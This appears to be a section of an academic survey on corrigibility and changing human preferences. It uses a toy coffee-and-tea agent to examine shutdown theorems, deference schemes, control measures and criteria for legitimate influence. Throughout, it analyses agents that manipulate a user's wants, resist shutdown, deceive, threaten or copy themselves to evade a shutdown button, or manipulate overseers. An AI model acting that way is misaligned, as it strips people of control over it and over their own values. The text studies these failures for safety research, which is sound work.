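So far, the agent in the two-day example has cared only about serving Ana. An agent may also prefer some states of the world for their own sake, because its designers wanted that or because training produced the preference by accident. Suppose the agent prefers a kitchen with no coffee in it. If Ana comes to want coffee, her desire will conflict with the agent's preference.

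### Adding the two goals together

The simplest design adds the agent's own goal to Ana's. The agent gains 4 if there is no coffee in the kitchen, plus w times Ana's satisfaction, judged by what she wants that day, minus costs.

| Plan | Score | w = 0.4 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, buy nothing, serve tea | 4 + 4.2w | **5.68** | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| Leave her alone, buy coffee, serve what she wants | 7.2w − 1 | 1.88 | 6.2 | 13.4 |
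| Persuade her to want coffee, buy it, serve it | 10w − 2 | 2 | 8 | **18** |
| Persuade her to stay with tea, buy nothing | 3 + 6w | 5.4 | **9** | 15 |

Persuading Ana to stay with tea raises her expected satisfaction from 4.2 to 6 but subtracts 1 from the agent's score, so it beats doing nothing when 1.8w exceeds 1, or when w is above about 0.56. Persuading her to want coffee adds another 4w, but the agent loses its coffee-free kitchen and a further 1 from its score. That plan is best when w is above 1.25.

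No weight w makes the agent buy the coffee and leave her alone. Compared with doing nothing, this plan gains 3w and loses 5, so the agent prefers it only if w is above about 1.67. The agent prefers it to persuading her to want coffee only if w is below about 0.36. Even a much weaker preference for a kitchen without coffee causes the same problem. If such a kitchen is worth k to the agent instead of 4, w must be between (1 + k)/3 and 0.36 for the agent to choose the intended plan, which is possible only if k is below about 0.07.

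When the agent gives moderate weight to Ana's satisfaction relative to its own preferences about the kitchen, it tries to make her want tea, so that it can satisfy her in a way that suits those preferences. Giving her satisfaction more weight only changes which desire the agent tries to give her.

### What a fixed utility function can't do

A small planning problem shows why a fixed ranking of outcomes can't make an agent accept whatever correction people choose. An agent plans over ten steps, and its reward depends on whether it ends up in state A, B or C. People are about to replace its policy with one that leads to A. The agent can let them, or it can disable the correction and go to any of the three states. The agent is weakly corrigible if letting them correct it is among its best options, and strictly corrigible if every best option lets them.

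If the agent's reward depends only on the final state, it earns as much by disabling a correction towards A and going to A anyway as by accepting the correction, so it is never strictly corrigible. It is weakly corrigible towards A only if no other state earns it more reward. But people may later prefer to send it to B or C. It is weakly corrigible towards all three only if all three earn the same reward, which leaves it with no goal to pursue.

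The reward could also depend on whether people corrected the agent. The designer could then rank every corrected ending above every uncorrected one, and the agent would never disable the correction. But if people would leave the agent alone unless it tricked them into correcting it, the same reward function would lead it to trick them. Similarly, an agent with a large enough w gains so much from satisfying a desire for coffee that it makes Ana want coffee.

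This argument has two limits. It treats a correction as a change of policy that gives the agent no information, whereas in the off-switch game the person's decision is evidence about what the agent should do. It also assumes that the ranof outcomes stays the same when the surroundings change. A method called attainable utility preservation avoids that assumption by penalising the agent for changing its ability to achieve various other goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing would lead to an immediate shutdown, preventing the shutdown carries a large penalty because it greatly changes that ability. The method gives the agent no general reason to shut itself down, but it works only in a narrow range of situations.

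A weaker version of the argument relies on counting reward functions. If the reward can distinguish a corrected A from an uncorrected A, B and C, there are four endings. Whatever the four rewards are, accepting the correction is strictly best in at most a quarter of the ways to assign them to the endings. This fraction is not a limit on the probability that a trained agent accepts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection to similar work by Turner and colleagues, arguing that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave. Thorstad objects to a related assumption, that training leaves an agent equally likely to have any reward function that fits its training. For example, someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. The result about accepting all three destinations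 doesn't depend on counting, so these objections don't affect it.

### Theorems about shutdown

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives a reason for wanting a shutdown button that applies directly to changing desires. Developers may only be able to build agents that pursue what people want *de re*. When people's wants change, they could use the button to shut those agents down and then build new ones. The button would partly substitute for a goal that tracks people's desires, provided that the old agents don't interfere with it.

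In Thornley's model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. The first theorem states that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one. This holds for agents that think at least one step ahead, prefer better chances of the outcomes they prefer, and don't care, apart from the effects, whether they have interfered with the button. Their preferences must also be consistent and not depend on which other options are available.

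The second theorem also assumes completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. It can then be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. By the first theorem, each such preference gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

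According to Thornley's third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. The weighted-sum agent treats Ana's change of mind the same way. With w at 1 and no coffee in the house, it gets 10 if she wants tea and 4 if she wants coffee, so it will give up 1 to keep her from switching.

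A designer could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that this dislike was general enough, since the agent can also mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training against each method might produce only a list of separate aversions. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent from interfering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

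### Caring about a request

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether someone has asked it to stop.

Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request can change the agent's decision in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, as in an assistance game. It also changes what interference means, because an agent that respects people's preferences will distinguish between preventing a shutdown nobody asked for and defying a request. Such an agent violates the condition that it doesn't care whether it has interfered. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad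 answers that this is far from showing that an agent would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe.

That is a good reply about catastrophes, but smaller conflicts are harder. Suppose w is 1, and on day 1 Ana asks the agent not to influence her. If the agent would lose more than 0.8 by ignoring this request, it leaves her alone but still buys no coffee, so she also has to ask it to keep some in the house. With both requests, the agent follows the intended plan if it would lose more than 1.8 by ignoring the first and more than 2 by ignoring the second.

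The requests protect Ana only once she has made them. Before she speaks, the agent expects a score of 9 from keeping her on tea. Afterwards it can get only 6.2, so it would sacrifice up to 2.8 points to stop her from making the requests. Thornley's worry therefore still applies before she makes them. Thorstad could answer that an agent with real respect for her wishes would also respect those she hasn't expressed yet. But the agent would then need a more general aversion, and Thornley doubts that training can reliably produce one.

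*ShutdownMod* (2026), whose contact authors include Thornley, tests whether agents stop when asked. It inserts a request to stop into recordings of agents at work, and the agent can check whether the request is genuine before deciding. The test also records the reasons agents give for carrying on, one of which is that the task takes priority.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. A second paper with the same main title, *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training agents to have no preference between any two courses of events of different lengths. The agents should still prefer a long life with more facts to an equally long life with fewer.

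The missing preference is a gap, which differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, an extra dollar a year for one job makes her prefer it, whereas if she has a gap between them, she still has no preference. A gap avoids the second theorem's conclusion because the agent can have no preference between a short life with five facts and a long life with four, five or six.

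An earlier online version of *The Shutdown Problem* centers on a rule called timestep dominance. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. The agent never chooses a dominated plan. A plan that spends resources only to delay shutdown is dominated because the agent accomplishes less whenever shutdown comes.

The same rule can apply to what Ana wants instead of when the agent shuts down. With w at 1, and with her day-2 want set from outside, the plans score as follows:

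| Plan | If she wants tea | If she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing, serve tea | 10 | 4 |
| Buy coffee, serve what she wants | 5 | 9 |
| Persuade her to stay with tea, buy nothing | 9 | 3 |
| Persuade her to want coffee, buy it, serve what she wants | 4 | 8 |

Persuasion is dominated in both directions, so the agent doesn't try to persuade Ana. Neither buying coffee nor buying nothing dominates the other, so the agent may do either. If it picks at random, Ana gets 5.2 on average.

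Training produces a similar kind of randomness about length. The agent earns less for choosing the same length again and again, so it learns to vary its choice. In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, which Thorstad examines, agents move around a grid and collect coins, and a button lets them extend the game. The researchers measured neutrality by

−Σ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l),

where L is the length of the game. This is highest when every length is equally likely. They measured usefulness by dividing the coins an agent collected by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, then averaging over lengths. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

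Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers two, an agent that picks each length half the time gets the highest possible usefulness score but collects only 1.5 coins on average. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects two. As the long game offers more coins, the loss grows without limit. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Whether the loss matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If people want to make that decision, an agent that doesn't try to keep itself running longer is doing what they asked.

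Another objection is that the gaps in an agent's preferences may not last. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A. It could swap A for B, then B for the worse A, and end up with something it likes less than what it started with. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. John Wentworth and David Lorell make a related claim, that such gaps lead agents into strictly dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes their claim and offers theorems in reply.

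An agent can avoid the bad swaps by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. One critic worries that it will then act as if it preferred the outcome of that plan, and stop its operators from changing it. If the agent has settled on serving tea, it could keep Ana from changing her mind. Proving that the agent avoids bad swaps doesn't rule this out.

It is also unclear whether training can produce these preferences. In a comment on *The Shutdown Problem*, a reader argued that if developers could make an AI care about such unlikely conditions, they could solve AI safety more simply by having it predict what people would have wanted it to do if humanity had agreed not to build AI before finding a full solution. The reader's point was that developers can do neither. The grid experiments show that small agents can learn to vary the length of a game, but not that capable agents planning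 in the wider world can learn these preferences.

### Deference first, the task last

Nayebi lets the agent keep its own goal but ranks it last. The agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which neither player sees everything and the agent can send messages. It receives five separate scores:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for the person's answer. It is −1 if the agent acts without waiting or switches itself off.
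2. Switch access is a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells her is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is a penalty for changing how the world scores on a range of other measures, again compared with doing nothing.
5. Task value is whatever the agent would otherwise pursue, with a size of at most B.

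The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where c is the smallest impact that has to count. If B is 10 and c is 0.1, the weights 1000, 600, 500, 400 and 1 will do. Nayebi proves that for a single round, every best policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible. It pursues the task only within those limits. Benavoli and colleagues, who also put obedience first, treat each act as a shutdown setting paired with everything else, and require that the preferences over each part don't depend on the other.

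A trained agent will learn the scores imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in its learned total, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its plan falls short of the best. The chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a forbidden impact is then at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

The Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions. With the weights above, they are 580, 580 and 20. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%, a perfect planner would need a learned total within 0.05 of the true one, on a scale that runs to about 2,500. Larger weights don't obviously help, because they also magnify any errors in the five scores.

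Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to machines that the agent builds, which must inherit the same five scores. The theorem has a discount factor γ, which says how much the next round counts compared with this one. It requires each Δ to exceed

(2γ/(1 − γ)) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

But Δ₃ is always less than α₄, and α₄ is less than a quarter of the sum in the second bracket, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The bound on the failure rate also grows quickly with the number of rounds. When γ is 0.1, five rounds multiply the bound by 11,111. The theorem therefore covers only very impatient agents over short periods, while Thornley's third theorem suggests that useful agents are patient.

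Nayebi proves that even a perfectly corrigible agent can harm the person on average, and that an agent can help her without being corrigible. In the single-round game, however, the five scores guarantee that she doesn't lose on average if Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution hold.

Nayebi also asks what anyone could guarantee if attackers rewrote the agent. The answer relies on the halting problem, which is that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever finish. An agent might run some arbitrary program and disable its off switch if the program finishes, so predicting whether the agent will do that requires knowing whether the program will finish. Nayebi concludes that no procedure can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but doesn't show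 what the agent will do after them. The result is about all possible agents, so it doesn't rule out a proof for one particular design.

For Ana, the outcome depends largely on what the low-impact score measures. If it includes whether the kitchen has coffee, buying coffee counts as an impact, and no task value can outweigh it. If it leaves out what she wants, persuasion doesn't count as an impact, and truthful persuasion also passes the third test. Ana is still protected if the agent must ask before trying to persuade her, because she can refuse.

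Suppose the agent does ask, and the low-impact score covers her wants but not the coffee. With w at 1 in the task value, the agent proposes to buy nothing, because that scores 8.2 and buying coffee scores 6.2. She can veto the agent's proposals in this game, but she can't order it to go shopping, so putting deference first gives her no control over what it fails to propose.

### Deference as the only goal

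The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Such an agent has no preference of its own about how Ana's kitchen should be, so it has no such preference to defend against her changes. It serves Ana only by making sure that she can direct and correct it, so its designer has to define what it means for her to be in control.

One possible measure compares what happens when she acts on her real wants with what would happen if she acted on different ones. For a want v and a different want v′, it is the average of

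(value by v if she acts on v) − (value by v if she acts on v′).

With only tea in the house, she gets tea whatever she asks for, so the measure is 0. If there is also coffee and the agent serves what she asks for, the measure is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. After paying 1 for the coffee, the agent scores 6.2 and follows the intended plan.

This works only if the agent can't change the probabilities. If it can, persuading Ana to want coffee scores 10 − 2 = 8. The measure also rises when mistakes become more harmful. If the wrong drink made her ill and was worth −4 instead of 0, the measure would rise from 7.2 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2, although she would be no better off. An agent with this goal could gain by putting her in situations where much depends on her choice.

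Being easy to correct also differs from doing what someone wants. Suppose that on Monday Ana tells the agent to bring her tea at eight the next morning. On Tuesday she wakes up wanting coffee, and the agent can tell, but she hasn't changed the order. An agent that serves her current wants brings coffee, while one that follows instructions brings tea. An agent that aims only to be correctable would probably remind her that she can change the order, and bring tea if it heard nothing. If it has guessed correctly and can't reach her, she loses a cup worth 10. But she knows what the agent will do, and its guesses never override what she said.

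Such an agent has no goal that would make it object to a harmful instruction. Its safety depends on who controls it and on whether training produced the intended goal or another that looks the same in tests.

### Why a settled goal conflicts with human control

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the conflict arises for almost any goal an agent regards as settled, not just odd ones like a coffee-free kitchen. A goal is settled in this sense if the agent thinks human overrides can't teach it anything about the goal and doesn't expect them to catch its mistakes.

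Let X be how much of its goal such an agent expects to achieve if nobody overrides it. If people override it with probability v, and an override reduces this by L on average, the agent expects to achieve only X − vL. With everything else held fixed, a lower v is better for the agent. Clark calls this claim nearly analytic, meaning that it follows almost directly from the definitions.

The claim doesn't determine what the agent will do. It could accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove them. Clark scores each response by

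qD − c − p(L′ − vL),

where q is the chance that it works, D is how much of the expected loss it recovers, c is its cost, p is the chance that it provokes an override, and L′ is the loss if it does. Accepting the risk scores 0.

Suppose that the agent cares only about its kitchen, and that Ana will buy coffee herself if she comes to want it. The agent then expects to lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Persuading her to stay with tea costs 1 and works for certain, so it gains 0.2. But if persuasion works only 90% of the time, and 5% of the time annoys her so much that she buys coffee at once, it scores

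0.9 × 1.2 − 1 − 0.05 × (4 − 1.2) = −0.06,

and the agent leaves her alone. A small risk of getting caught is enough here.

An agent that wants people to flourish can't achieve this by destroying them, but it may still gain by manipulating the few who can override it. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare and the manipulation harms only those few, the harm barely lowers the total. Clark shows that this harm can deter the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulating them would recover.

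As a rough illustration, Clark takes 20,000 overseers in a world of 8.1 billion people. The agent would be deterred only from manipulation that recovered less than about 0.00025% of its goal. For 10,000 people with 200 overseers among them, the limit would be 2%. These figures assume that everything the agent could achieve is worth as much as the population's total welfare. If the agent can succeed only by manipulating the public as well, the harm counts for much more. Under some theories of welfare, everyone also loses when nobody can hold a ruler to account, and a goal based on such a theory would deter the agent however few overseers there were.

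In Ana's home, the person in charge is also the person the agent serves. Her share of the population is 1, so her losses aren't diluted. The goal protects her only if it counts manipulation as a loss to her, which the values in the two-day example don't do.

The weakest point of Clark's argument is the assumption that the agent's goal is settled. A competent agent could reasonably expect people to catch some of its mistakes, and might then prefer to keep their oversight. Clark accepts this and says it is contested how often real systems hold settled goals. The argument also excludes agents with incomplete preferences, such as those Thornley proposes. Clark's formula covers only one round, so it leaves out an agent that first weakens people's ability to detect interference and then removes them.

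### The two-day verdicts

In the table, the coffee-free kitchen is worth 4 to the agent, except in the last row, where the agent has no such preference. The values to Ana do not include the agent's gain.

| Design | What the agent does | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | Persuades her to stay with tea | 5 |
| Weighted sum, w = 2 | Persuades her to want coffee and serves it | 8 |
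| The same with w = 1 and enough respect for her two requests | Buys coffee, serves what she asks for | 6.2 |
| No preference between outcomes in which her wants differ, w = 1 | Buys nothing, or buys coffee and serves what she asks for | 4.2 or 6.2 |
| Deference first, with w = 1 in the task value | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
| Path-specific weighted sum, w = 1 | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
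| Path-specific weighted sum, w = 2 | Buys coffee, serves what she asks for | 6.2 |
| Her control as the only goal, with fixed probabilities | Buys coffee, serves what she asks for | 6.2 |

In the path-specific rows, Ana's satisfaction is scored by the wants she would have had without the agent, so the agent has no motive to persuade her. The agent still counts buying coffee as a loss of 5, because it spends 1 in the shop and loses a kitchen worth 4, so it buys coffee only if w is above about 1.67.

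A designer who knows about the agent's preference can raise w to overcome it. But suppose the designer gave the agent that preference because someone else in the house is trying to give up coffee. A weight of 2 would then let Ana's 30% chance of wanting coffee override that person's interest, and the formula doesn't determine whether it should.

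## Deciding which changes of mind to follow

An agent that serves whatever Ana wants needs a rule for when her wants have changed. In the two-day example, it simply sees which drink she wants on day 2. A real assistant has only what she says and does. If she asked for tea yesterday and asks for coffee today, there are at least five possible causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise in the answer | Ana is on the phone and says "coffee" when she means "tea". |
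| A passing impulse | She asks for coffee at midnight, as she often does, and regrets it in the morning. |
| New information | She finds out that the tea in the cupboard has gone stale. |
| A considered change of values | After months of thought about how tea pickers live, she gives up tea. |
| A change produced by the agent | The agent has praised coffee to her every morning for a month. |

The agent hears the same request in all five cases, but few people would want it to react the same way each time. If Ana misspoke, what she wants hasn't changed. If she learned that the tea is stale, she asks for something different but still wants a drink that tastes good. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates wants into four layers: immediate urges, goals that are means to something else, a person's idea of who she is, and abstract values. A craving involves only Ana's urges, and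 news about the tea changes only her choice of means. A decision made for the pickers' sake involves her values and perhaps her idea of herself.

The agent can contribute to any of these changes. It can confuse her with a badly worded question, tempt her at midnight, tell her about the stale tea, or argue with her about the pickers. Even asking can influence her. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment if they heard its survival rate than if they heard the matching death rate. They also cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

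### Inconsistent answers about kidneys

People are inconsistent even about serious questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, how much they drank before diagnosis, and how long they had waited. The study had five sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

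When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. People who took more facts into account, or who took longer to answer, were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise. The greater inconsistency on harder comparisons is weak support for this, because small random variations in judgement, even if they were the same size for every comparison, would also change answers most often when the patients were nearly equal.

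Their measure of consistency also can't distinguish noise from a change of mind, because it only counts how often a person gives her usual answer. Someone who alternates between two patients over ten answers gets the same score as someone who picks one patient five times and then the other five times. To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

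They also trained three kinds of AI model to predict the answers. Two were neural networks trained on one participant at a time, and the third was GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on everyone's answers. The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, consistency of answers and agreement between sessions. The upper half on both measures included 147 people, and the lower half on both included 153. For one kind of neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the less stable group. For GPT-2 the gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all groups.

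Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a predictor that knows her usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time. The results over time are better evidence of change. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors in the less stable group increased with the number of questions since training. The increase was significant for three of the four sessions they trained on and narrowly missed significance for the other. Steady noise wouldn't produce an increase, so these participants either changed their minds or became less careful.

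In a study by Keswani and colleagues, participants with consistent answers came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, but their choices don't show why. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should probably ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change. Existing techniques each handle only one of these causes. Giving more weight to recent answers suits a real change of mind, while training methods that tolerate errors suit noise. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and refer to a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to ask which evaluative concepts lie behind an action. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over several days, so the study offers little evidence about doctors or about changes that take years.

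An agent that can't learn a person's reasons can still ask her again. Suppose Ana names the wrong drink 10% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that she has switched from tea to coffee. If she says "coffee" once, the chance that she wants it is only about 8%. Serving coffee is worth 0.83 and serving tea 5.5, so the agent should serve tea. If the agent asks again and she repeats "coffee", the chance rises to 45%. Coffee is now worth 4.5 and tea 3.3, so the agent should serve coffee. This assumes her slips are independent, and repeating the question won't help if the question itself confuses her.

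### Alice and her instruction

Repeating the question doesn't settle what to do about an impulse, because a person with a craving will give the same answer twice. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

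Alice's first instruction is a precommitment, a step someone takes now to limit what they can do later. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song, and told them to ignore any order to untie him. Like Ulysses, Alice foresaw her later request, so the request alone gives the assistant no evidence that she had overlooked something. If the assistant obeys the request, she loses a way of controlling her own behaviour.

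Research on present bias, which Kanwal and Tran review, helps explain why Alice might want this control. People often plan to wait for a better option when both options are far off, then choose the immediate one when the time comes. Suppose fast food gives Alice 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and does 10 units of harm to her health later, and that she counts everything after today at half its value. The day before, she values the meal at 3 − 5 = −2, but on the day she values it at 6 − 5 = 1. Only the date has changed, and she can predict the reversal.

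But the later Alice may know something that the earlier one didn't. Her health may have improved, or her doctor's advice may have changed. She is also the one who has to live with the refusal. If she can never withdraw the instruction, the assistant has a fixed goal, and any mistake in that goal is permanent. Pettigrew's averaging doesn't resolve the dispute, because it gives most weight to selves whose values are close to the current self's, so it favours whichever Alice is deciding.

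One compromise is to let her withdraw the instruction with a day's notice. Withdrawing it today would then affect only tomorrow's meal, which she values at −2, so a craving won't lead her to withdraw the instruction. If she has really come to care less about her health and now counts the later harm as 5, tomorrow's meal is worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to her, and she will withdraw it. The delay would be a bad rule when she has an urgent reason to change the instruction, for example if she were diabetic and needed sugar at once.

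It also wouldn't help in the second version of the story, where Carroll and colleagues suppose that the assistant was trained with rewards for Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, although her earlier self would have been horrified. Her new preference is stable, so she would confirm it after any delay. The objection to following it depends on how she acquired it.

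### Judging a change by how it came about

In *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. Suppose Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it too, but only because she joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Most people would object only to what happened to Elsa, even though she and Daniel now have the same taste.

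The proposed difference is self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it at any point, whereas the cult's methods took that ability away from Elsa. Many cases lie between these. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them one video after another. They didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the system may have exploited compulsive habits, but it put much less pressure on Finley than the cult did on Elsa.

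Self-determination is too weak a test for some changes and too strict for others. Suppose someone is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1% more like a murderer. He chooses each pill freely, but each one makes him more willing to take the next. Other changes are hard to stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous, but a person might still have good reason to choose one. Antidepressants can change what someone cares about in ways she couldn't have assessed in advance, but few people think this makes treatment wrong.

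An agent can also violate the requirement not to prevent legitimate change even if it never persuades anyone to adopt new values. For example, an agent violates it by keeping Ana drinking tea to avoid buying coffee. An assistant violates it by treating Alice's first instruction as permanent after months of careful thought have changed her mind.

### Trusting some later judgements

Another criterion is whether the person would trust her later judgement. It comes from the study of belief, where van Fraassen's reflection principle holds that a rational person defers to her own future opinions. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the future self as an adviser whose judgement the person trusts completely, and amends the principle for cases where she has lost information. For example, someone who expects to forget what she had for lunch shouldn't defer to what she will believe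 about it next year.

Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, applies the principle to AI. Suppose an AI fully trusts all its later beliefs, including those that people will train into it. For any claim X, it then satisfies

P_now(X) = E[ P_later(X) ].

If the AI predicts on Tuesday that people will say on Wednesday that it should already have shut down, it shuts down on Tuesday. This solves one form of the problem of fully updated deference, since the AI acts on corrections before it receives them. But acting on predicted approval also gives the AI a reason to manipulate people. If it can talk Ana into liking coffee and predicts that she will then approve, it already treats persuading her as right.

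Demski proposes that the AI trust later judgements selectively, according to how people reached them. It would ignore approval it got by manipulating people or taking over their feedback channel. People similarly discount what they think when drunk or exhausted, and many avoid heroin even though they expect they would want more after taking it. Alice's instruction is a crude version of this, because it rejects every later request for unhealthy food, whatever her state of mind. She could instead tell the assistant to ignore these requests when she is hungry late at night but listen to them after she has talked to her doctor.

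This leaves the question of which judgements count as legitimate. Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values, and lists dozens of signs of it, such as valid logic, few assumptions, and the absence of a conclusion chosen in advance. Demski hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve it. A commenter doubts that this process would lead to a single result, because people's ideas of legitimacy conflict and different starting points could lead to different results, with the supporters of each rejecting the others. An AI that wrongly classed an honest objection as illegitimate would also have no reason to act on it, so a mistake could leave the AI unwilling to accept correction.

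### Limits on how far wants may move

Kanwal and Tran think it is unrealistic to ask an AI system not to influence what people want. They propose that it should try to improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

1. Inner coherence: the total conflict between layers of her wants stays below a limit. If each layer recommends actions with certain probabilities, a designer can measure the conflict by how far those probabilities differ.
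2. Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she doesn't regret the course of events by more than a set amount.
3. Bounded influence: her wants don't move too far, or too quickly, from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
4. Epistemic integrity: her factual errors about matters that affect her wants aren't expected to grow.
5. Empowerment: when the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

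The constraint on influence can be written as a budget. Let θₜ be her wants at time t, π the system's policy, π₀ the baseline, and d a measure of distance. At each step,

Δₜ = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] ),

and the system must keep every Δₜ below one limit and their sum below another. The baseline can depend on the system's role. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what pupils care about. This avoids the awkward result that good teaching counts as a departure from doing nothing.

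In the second version of Alice's story, she has no regrets at the end, so the assistant satisfies reflective endorsement. But it violates epistemic integrity if it soothed her by making her underestimate the risks. If it left her beliefs accurate and only made her care less about her health, bounded influence is the main protection, and it works only if the designer has chosen a suitable baseline and limits.

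The formula for Δₜ can also miss influence because it compares averages. Suppose a user would stay in the middle on a political question if left alone. A system that tosses a coin and pushes her to one extreme or the other leaves her expected position unchanged, so Δₜ is zero. Comparing full probability distributions would detect this influence. The paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments, and Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of distances, limits and baselines open. They also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

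### Whether manipulation has an exact definition

All these criteria depend on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influence. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that this distinction has an exact definition useful for building AI. Byrnes argues that people ordinarily understand manipulation by tracing an action back to someone's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. This treats the will as having no causes of its own, but everyone's desires have causes, including hunger, upbringing and what other people say. The better an AI can predict someone, the less use it will have for the idea that the person's choices begin with them.

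Byrnes also thinks that people's choice of words depends on whether they approve. They call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, and people who are good at influencing others usually think of themselves as inspiring them. An AI that wanted some outcome and also wanted not to manipulate anyone might shift people's standards little by little while regarding what it did as helpful advice. The post considers several ways to make the distinction precise and finds a problem with each:

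| Proposed test | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Compare a person's wants with what they would be if the AI did nothing | True information can change them too |
| Compare them with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection | There may be no definite answer, and it is unclear how to train an AI to aim for it |
| Forbid the AI to aim at what she ends up wanting | An AI that doesn't care what people conclude will explain things badly |
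| Penalise the AI for large effects | Good advice can have large effects |
| Rely on people's judgement of which influence is good | The AI can gradually change that judgement |

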